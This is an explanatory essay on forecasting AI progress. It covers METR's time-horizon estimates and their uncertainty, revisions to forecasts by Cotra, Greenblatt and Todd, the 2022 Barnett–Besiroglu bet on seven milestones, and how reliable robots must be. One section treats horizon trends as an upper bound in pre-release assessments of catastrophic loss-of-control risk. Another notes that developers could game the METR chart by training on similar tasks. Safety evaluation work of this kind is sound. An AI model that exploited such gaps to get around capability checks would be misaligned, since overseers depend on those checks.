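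The newest model's horizon is the hardest to measure because the estimate depends on the few tasks long enough to challenge that model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes how one such estimate undermined a forecast only seven weeks old.

### From task lengths to a horizon

The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to complete it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

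The contractors average about five years of relevant experience. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that they know much less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so an experienced employee would probably be faster.

The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

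Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. METR measures difficulty by how long the task takes humans, whereas the index infers it from the models' scores.

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at h = 12 hours, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. By the formula, the model should succeed on 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a threshold in hours means little without a success rate.

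A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra made the forecast on 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about 5 hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median because progress might have sped up.

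That was a reasonable reading of the data. On METR's original task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a time horizon of about 26 hours by the end of 2026. For models since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days, which gives 62 hours, well above Cotra's 80th percentile.

METR then estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but found the results on individual tasks hard to dismiss. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months of progress left in the year, Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours before the year ended.

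Going from 12 to 100 hours takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. If the 12-hour starting point was right, Cotra's new guess required progress only slightly faster than the trend since 2023.

### What two models can establish

The doubling time implied by two models is:

doubling time = time between releases / log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

An increase from 5 to 12 hours is 1.26 doublings, which over 2.5 months gives a doubling time of about 2 months. This doubling time depends heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.6, even if the estimate for Opus 4.5 stays at exactly 5 hours.

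| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 5.3 | 30 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 4.8 months |
| Same β for every model | 8.4 | 3.3 months |
| METR's main estimate | 12 | 2.0 months |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 66 | 0.7 months |

The two middle rows come from METR's (2026) study of modelling choices, and each reflects a reasonable way to analyse the same results. These choices would also shift the estimate for Opus 4.5 a little, so the doubling times in those rows are approximate.

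Opus 4.5 also had a wide interval, from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.6. The overlap exaggerates the doubt about whether the horizon grew, because both models attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy or badly timed task affects both estimates, and much of that error cancels out in a comparison.

Results from two models can therefore be good evidence of which is better. For example, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts on four machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR listed only tasks on which Opus 4.5 had room to improve, which makes the newer model look somewhat better. The pace of progress is much harder to establish because the releases were so close together.

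Suppose the true doubling time is 4.3 months and the estimate of the latest model's time horizon is twice the true value, which adds one doubling. Over 2.5 months, the horizon doubles 0.6 times but appears to double 1.6 times, so the apparent doubling time is 1.6 months. Over three years, the same error turns 8.4 doublings into 9.4, and the apparent doubling time falls only to 3.8 months.

METR's fits to many models are steadier, but they still depend on the starting year. The table extends each fit to the end of 2026 from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours.

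| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 114 hours |
| Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about 61 days | about 480 hours |

The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is narrow compared with the range from two models. But choosing between the first three rows changes the forecast by a factor of five.

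### Why the longest tasks dominate the uncertainty

METR's suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14 in the original version, and none over 30 hours. METR has human completion times for only five of the 31. It calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing a random selection of task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. If a selection leaves out the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, little stops the fitted horizon from rising far beyond 30 hours, which explains how the interval's upper end can be 66 hours.

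In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that at an earlier stage of the chart, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes there lengthened the horizon considerably. A developer could get those successes by training on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems.

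Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model may just be very good at this kind of work, but then its 12-hour horizon partly reflects how many such tasks METR happened to include.

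Errors in the task lengths also affect the estimated horizons. METR estimates that a single contractor's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks labelled longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only.

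A few failures on very short tasks can inflate the estimate, because they make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR also tested versions of the curve by predicting results on held-out groups of related tasks. The most accurate version used the same slope β for every model and puts Opus 4.6's horizon a little above 8 hours.

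These corrections mostly lower the estimate, so 12 hours was probably too high. The corrected estimates all still fall within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### The November 2026 update

By late 2026 METR had to add much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

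A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It is much longer than the two months implied by the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The fits to many models were a much better guide to 2026 than that jump.

The 27 hours should not be compared directly with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the 27-hour model came out between September and November, the comparison gives a doubling time of six to eight months, about twice the 3.6 months METR measured. Working backwards from 27 hours at METR's rate puts Opus 4.6 at roughly 4 to 7 hours on the new tasks. That range includes METR's corrected March estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, which suggests the estimate from the old suite was too high.

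METR's earlier move to the 228-task suite had already changed individual estimates a lot. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. A forecast about a horizon should therefore name the version of the suite, just as a forecast about SWE-bench should name the scaffold.

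Which of Cotra's two forecasts looks better depends on the tasks used to measure time horizons. On the new tasks, a horizon of 27 hours in late November would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December at a doubling time of 3.6 months. This would be inside Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours and far below the revised guess of over 100. On the old scale, which can no longer measure the best models, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February. If that estimate is right, the same doubling time gives 96 hours by the end of the year, close to the revised guess.

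The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time is less affected because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR tended to hire stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

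A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

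This weakens any trend that includes GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, but it doesn't explain the recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. That is one doubling every 113 days, all of it beyond the easy stretch.

### Horizons and real work

METR's update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a 27-hour horizon on checkable software tasks is weak evidence of the length of research project a model could run.

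*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap between forecasts and the data that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. It starts from an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, obtained by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

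The 26.7 hours is almost certainly too high, since METR's 50% horizon in November was about the same length and an 80% horizon should be much shorter. If the 80% horizon were 6 hours, the gap to OpenAI's figure would be about 30-fold. Impossible tasks could explain some of that gap. If 15% of the tasks in a company's data are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job that a company can hand to a model.

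Very long horizons may also be hard to interpret. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, while a months-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. But if it worked even partly, a threshold of 1,000 hours would not be much harder to reach than one of 100.

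### The longer trend or the recent one

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued against relying too much on recent models. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The faster pace in 2025 could have been a single jump when o3 came out, followed by ordinary progress. Greenblatt had also thought that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Developers did expand it, but GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours.

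Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, roughly midway between the historical and the 2025 rates. At that rate, the time horizon would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. Extending METR's November 2026 figures gives 80 hours in about May 2027.

There were reasonable arguments for using the longer trend. A longer record contains more models, so one lucky estimate matters less. Some causes of fast progress are also temporary. For example, developers can increase reinforcement learning quickly while it uses a small share of their computing power, but once the share is large, further growth requires more computing power overall. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts for 2025 also show that extrapolating from a recent burst of progress can overestimate future scores.

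The best argument for giving recent models more weight is that developers now train models differently. A fit that starts in 2019 mostly describes models from before reasoning training. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It did not find the same speed-up on a version of WeirdML, but its data for that benchmark covered only about a year before reasoning models. The case for the recent trend is therefore stronger for METR's software tasks than for work that is hard to score.

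Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, made the same compromise as Greenblatt: his forecasts were often halfway between the slow and fast trends. Progress followed the fast one, and he later judged the compromise a mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

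Todd's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025. The time-horizon forecast was more accurate. Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, which models reached in April 2026. Todd's prediction of 6 hours still looked on track in October.

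Extrapolating the recent trend would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored 18.7% and the best model a year later scored 40.7%, a rise of 1.09 in log-odds. Another rise of that size would have brought the score to 67% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 94% by September. Todd also admits giving too little weight to further acceleration.

One fast period cannot prove that recent trends are always the better guide, and Todd's forecasts, like those in the 2025 survey, were not independent tests. But averaging the trends also has a weakness. A forecaster in January 2026 might have thought the 196-day and 89-day trends equally likely. Starting from 5 hours, they give 21 and 114 hours for the end of the year. Averaging the two growth rates gives 49 hours, which neither trend predicts. A forecast that puts half its probability around each outcome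 describes the uncertainty better than a narrow range around 49 hours.

Some evidence now points to further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research explains most of the increase. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A speed-up at one company also may not shorten the doubling time for public models by the same factor.

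### The trend as a safety bound

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 as an assessment of whether GPT-5 or near-future models posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. If the argument for safety is that near-future models' time horizons will be too short to be dangerous, it needs an upper bound that those horizons are unlikely to exceed, not just a best guess.

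The August 2025 figures are enough to calculate such a bound for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, with an upper limit of 4 hours 41 minutes. Six months is 1.35 doublings at Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025.

| Starting point in August 2025 | Doubling time | Projection for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's estimate | 210 days | 4.2 hours |
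| GPT-5's estimate | 135 days | 5.8 hours |
| Upper end of GPT-5's interval | 135 days | 11.9 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Even the bound that combined the faster trend with the upper end of GPT-5's interval left no margin above this estimate. A bound based on the historical trend would have been too low by a factor of almost three.

The change of suite accounts for part of the difference. On the suite that METR used for Opus 4.6, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, with an upper limit of 8 hours. With a doubling time of 135 days, the central projection is 9 hours and the upper limit is 20 hours. A danger threshold of 40 hours would have been well above that limit but below the 66 hours at the top of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR could therefore have had more trouble ruling out a dangerous horizon after testing a model near the limit of what the suite can measure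 than a forecaster had six months earlier.

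## A 2022 bet on seven milestones

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet money on an upper limit for AI progress. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, had given a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these events would happen by a deadline:

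1. A model scores above 80% in every MMLU subject.
2. A developer trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing power that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator or code.
4. A model reaches more than 80% top-1 strict accuracy on the competition-level problems in APPS.
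5. An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. A robot reliably loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Both conceded in 2023, before any of the seven had clearly happened.

### Terms and stakes

Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 that at least two of the events would happen by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the same outcome by 1 January 2030. To expect a profit, Tomás B. needed more than a 50% chance of winning and Helm-Burger more than 75%.

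The small number of takers was weak evidence about what people believed. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no clear reason to accept a bet that required 75% confidence, even on easier milestones. Commenters also pointed out that money is worth little after a catastrophe and that Helm-Burger's possible gain of 33% over almost eight years was less than an index fund would probably earn. One suggested remedy was for the doubter to pay immediately and be repaid with interest if the world was still intact at the deadline.

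For the three benchmarks, a milestone counted only if a public document reported the score. A model that could pass APPS would not count if no one tested it, so missing evaluations favoured Barnett and Besiroglu. The rules also excluded results from models trained on test questions.

### The misjudgement of MATH

MATH has 12,500 problems, 5,000 of them in the test set. When Barnett and Besiroglu wrote their offer, they believed the best model solved 6.9%. Within three months, Google's Minerva had solved more than 50%. In log-odds, this gain was over half the distance from 6.9% to the 90% threshold.

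Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time, having relied until then on descriptions by other people, including the benchmark's creators, and on the hard examples people chose for blog posts. Many of the problems only required putting numbers into a standard formula. The 6.9% was misleading too, because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with extra training on mathematics. Nobody had given a larger model the same training, so the score was weak evidence of what the best models of 2022 could do.

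Barnett cut the estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, the break-even points for the two bets. But Barnett brought the expected date of general AI forward by only a few years, reasoning that MATH had turned out to be easy. A commenter on the other side replied that this was still a reason to expect faster progress, since existing models evidently had abilities nobody had brought out. Barnett declined the commenter's offer of a second bet with a replacement for MATH, because finding a good replacement would have taken the careful work that the first bet had lacked.

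MATH was harder than Barnett came to think. Barnett later estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine and concluded that a model needed only basic competence to pass 90%. Even then, a model that solved every routine problem would have to solve half of the others. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* counts 1,324 test problems at the highest of the five difficulty levels. A model that solved everything below that level would score 73.5% and would have to solve 62% of the hardest problems to reach 90%.

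### The trends Barnett had not extended

In a retrospective, Barnett reviews all seven milestones and finds poor reasoning behind almost every one. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett added that simply extending past trends would have predicted a loss.

For MMLU, the trend suggested scores above 90% within a few years. Barnett had also thought that guessing earned 20%, when it earns 25%, and now considered 80% a low bar. A commenter disagreed because people without special training score far below that. The retrospective was probably too harsh, because the trend was for the average score, while the milestone covered every subject. Some official answers are wrong, so a model could not reach 80% in every subject through knowledge alone. These errors made the milestone one of the safest to bet against, though nobody mentioned them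 at the time.

The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling about every six months. Barnett wrote that another three and a half years of this would easily meet the second condition. Seven doublings multiply computing power by 128, but costs grow more slowly because chips become cheaper to use. According to Fortune (2024), computing power grew about fourfold a year and efficiency about 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled each year. At that rate, costs rise 47-fold in three and a half years, enough to reach $1 billion from about $21 million.

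The 10^30 alternative was much further away. The first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025. Reaching 10^30 from there would take about 13 doublings, or until late 2031 at six months each. The two halves of the condition were never close to equivalent, because if a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, $1 billion buys about 7×10^26 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^30.

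Barnett had missed that wrong programs could pass the APPS tests. For the Tesla milestone, Barnett had wanted a standard close to human driving but had not worked out what that meant in miles. At one major mistake per 100,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would make one about every eight years, which is not an exceptional record.

The olympiad condition used criteria from AI researcher Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, gave at least 16%. Daniel Paleka, a former olympiad medallist, argued that gold was easier than Christiano assumed. An olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and several of the five easiest in 2015 were of types that suit a computer. A specialised program might have solved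 those five, scoring 35 points, without coming close to solving the sixth.

Only the dishwashing prediction still seemed right to Barnett.

### At least two out of seven

Each of the seven events sounded difficult, but the other side needed only two of them. If the events are independent and each has probability p, then:

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − p)^7 − 7p(1 − p)^6

The second term is the chance that none happens, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. If p is 20%, the chance of at least two is 1 − 0.210 − 0.367, or about 42%. An even-odds bet against that outcome is therefore reasonable, but its advantage is small. If p is 23%, the chance of at least two rises to about 50%, and the bet has no advantage.

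The events were not independent, because better general methods for training AI would help with several of them. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, in which each event has a 65% chance, and a 75% chance of slow progress, in which each has a 5% chance. Each event still has a 20% chance overall.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of each event | Chance of at least two |
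|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25% | 65% | 99% |
| Slow progress | 75% | 5% | 4% |
| Both combined | | 20% | 28% |

The shared cause lowers the chance of at least two events from 42% to 28%, because the successes cluster in the fast scenario. A shared cause can also raise that chance. If each event has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least two is 4%. If the events can happen only in a scenario that has a 10% chance, and each has a 50% chance within it, each event still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least two is 9%. A forecaster who multiplies small separate probabilities can therefore badly underestimate the risk of losing this kind of bet.

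When milestones are correlated, meeting the first one also makes the others more likely. In the two-scenario example, meeting the MATH milestone raises the probability of fast progress from 25% to 81%. The chance of meeting at least one of the other six is then 86%, compared with 74% if the milestones are independent. Conceding such a bet early can be sensible, even when most of the milestones still look distant.

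The forecaster's mistakes can be correlated too. For several milestones, Barnett and Besiroglu had not checked the trend or the test, and this made several of their probabilities too low. Adding more milestones of the same kind would not have protected them. The physical tasks gave somewhat more variety, since a new way of training models to reason about mathematics does little to help a robot handle a plate.

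### The concessions and the outcome

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. He expected to lose and thought a win would probably rest on a technicality. People had also begun to claim victory early. One commenter suggested that a planned £900 million British supercomputer might meet the $1 billion condition, and Barnett explained that the condition applied to the cost of a single training run, not the machine.

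Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid. The best MATH score in the *Gemini* report's comparison was then 53.2%, for Gemini Ultra, so Besiroglu was still relying on a forecast.

The forecast was right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its first reasoning model, o1, scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem, against 60.3% for GPT-4o. According to a note in *simple-evals-continue*, a copy of OpenAI's testing code, OpenAI tested o1 and later models on a 500-problem version instead of the full test set. Sampling error on 500 problems is about 2 points either way, too small to put the result in doubt. Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists independent scores of 96% or more for three later models, released in 2025.

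The olympiad milestone followed in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. It worked from the official problem statements within the 4.5-hour limit for each session, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached silver standard with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems for them and the computation took two to three days.

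OpenAI also reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, with no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the criteria. The other side therefore won the 2026 bet by July 2025, more than five months before the deadline. The same two events settle the 2030 bet. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

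| Milestone | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| MATH above 90% | Met by September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold | Met in July 2025 |
| MMLU above 80% in every subject | No full set of passing scores published |
| APPS competition level above 80% | No published score for the strongest models |
| Training run of the stated size | 10^30 not reached; $1 billion unsettled |

OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 90.8% on MMLU and beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but showed results for only seven of them. Two of the three benchmark milestones lack the scores needed to settle them. Barnett had anticipated this possibility, writing on Manifold that he was highly likely to lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks in the bet. Traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning in a copy of the market from February 2025, when MATH was the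 only milestone clearly met.

The $1 billion condition is the hardest to judge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all its released models. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* projected that single runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. In July 2026, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* still put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These estimates mostly spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, whereas the bet used rental prices, which include the cloud company's profit. A run estimated at $500 million would meet the condition if renting the chips cost more than twice that amount.

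A company could afford such a run by now. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving customers and running many experiments, so it doesn't show the cost of any single run.

The two physical milestones needed other kinds of evidence, though neither milestone could have changed the result of the bet. Tesla would have to publish error rates that include the mistakes a human driver prevented, since crash figures for supervised cars leave those out. The robot milestone would require a demonstration with a measured failure rate below 1%.

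### Benchmarks and the economy

Barnett expected to lose the bet but denied that it implied a belief in imminent general AI. Barnett saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. AI systems had been mastering benchmarks since 2012, and researchers had responded each time with a harder one. The bet used benchmarks mainly because people who disagreed about AI's economic effects could still agree that high scores would come first.

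In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Barnett defined transformative AI by the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. Barnett's median forecast was 2047, and the most likely date was around 2035. The long delay reflected possible regulation, unrelated disasters and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. Without these problems, Barnett leaned towards a date before 2039.

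After the concession, a commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim of dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett answered with separate forecasts under two definitions of AI. Over two years, Barnett's median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically changes human life. Losing the bet did not prove the original claim, because the milestones could be met in many futures without dangerous AI by 2029.

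A more serious reply was that economic growth is the wrong thing to forecast, because AI could cause a catastrophe while people still did most jobs, particularly if regulation slowed its use in ordinary businesses more than its development. Barnett agreed that risk was probably more important but thought growth was easier to date, since a gradual loss of control might have no clear starting point.

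Economic history supports Barnett on the delay. One commenter cited research, which Barnett had also relied on, showing that the potential of general-purpose technologies can be obvious decades before they raise output. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and fast growth driven by information technology came only in the following decade.

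Another commenter thought AI might bypass the delay by speeding up its own development. AI companies could automate large parts of their research without waiting for other industries to adopt AI, and each better model would help build the next. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is early evidence for this.

Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), agrees that adoption will be slow, but gives a 50% chance that less than four years after AI can do 90% of knowledge work, it will clearly surpass the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. Alexander expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so superhuman AI would probably arrive first. World output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, which fits Barnett's forecast, but on Alexander's view growth would look much the same shortly before superhuman AI.

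## Robotics thresholds and the slower pace of physical tasks

Barnett still defended only one of his seven predictions from the 2022 bet afterwards, that robots would not soon handle a dishwasher reliably. Metaculus' general AI question also has a robotics condition, the assembly of a model Ferrari, which Ånestrand thought AI would probably meet last. This condition demands much less reliability because the robot only has to succeed once, whereas a dishwashing robot must almost never make a mistake.

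### How reliable each robot has to be

Barnett and Besiroglu wrote strict rules for the dishwashing milestone. A public video or report must give the robot's malfunction rate and let readers work out how long it takes to remove and stack at least 10 dishes. The robot must take less than 120% of the average human time. The dishes must start in natural positions, which rules out a precisely pre-programmed routine. Anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish counts as an error, and the error rate across full loading-and-unloading tests must be below 1%.

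If a robot makes an error in a share p of its tests, then over n tests:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)^n

A robot with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 tests without an error. If a robot completes about 300 tests without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. More generally, after n tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

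Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's error rate is below 1% takes 299 tests if it makes no errors, or 473 if it makes one. A robot with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without an error. The rules of the bet require proof "to a very high level of confidence" but don't specify 95%. Ten flawless tests would not be enough, because a robot that makes an error in one test out of five would complete all ten without an error 11% of the time.

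The standard for each movement is even stricter. In a test with 10 dishes, the robot handles each dish at least twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. For fewer than 1% of tests to contain an error, the robot can make at most about one error per 2,000 handlings.

Metaculus accepts a single demonstration of the Ferrari task, or a sufficiently similar demonstration. Its criteria include no time limit and no penalty for failed attempts. A robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45.

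Suppose the assembly takes 200 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 98.5% of the time will finish about 5% of its attempts, which is enough for a developer who is willing to keep retrying. To finish 99% of them, it has to get each step right 99.995% of the time, making about 1/300 as many mistakes.

The Robot Olympics show how much the number of tasks counted as completed depends on the success rate required. Roboticist Benjie Holson designed these 15 household challenges, which include using a key and buttoning a shirt, and expected them to take years. Briefly's *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected* reports that Physical Intelligence, a start-up that builds general-purpose robot models, completed 11 of them within three months. But *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), puts the robot's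 average success rate on its Olympic tasks at around 52%. Requiring a 99% success rate instead of a single success would probably reduce the count from 11 to few or none.

### Dishwashers and other household chores

The best public dishwasher demonstration comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot unloads a dishwasher, stacks the dishes in cabinets, reloads the machine and starts it. The robot completes 61 actions in four minutes without human help. Figure doesn't give a success rate or say how many attempts the robot made. At four minutes each, 300 runs would take 20 hours plus the time to reset the kitchen, so testing time alone probably doesn't explain the missing success rate.

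The demonstration also fails the bet's speed limit, which is 120% of the human time. Rivière and Denain judged the robot roughly 40% slower than a person, which means it needs about 140% or 167% of the human time, depending on how they calculated the figure. They also noted that it handled only larger items, not cutlery, and that Figure had not shown it working in a new kitchen. A robot from another company, Sunday, could handle cutlery, and the company said it worked in houses it had never seen, but it was at least four times slower than a person.

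By June 2026 the Chinese company GigaAI had started household tests of its first 100 SeeLight S1 robots. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, describe one of them heating food, clearing the table and loading a dishwasher in a model apartment. This suggests what the robots can attempt, but a visit to a model apartment can't establish their error rate.

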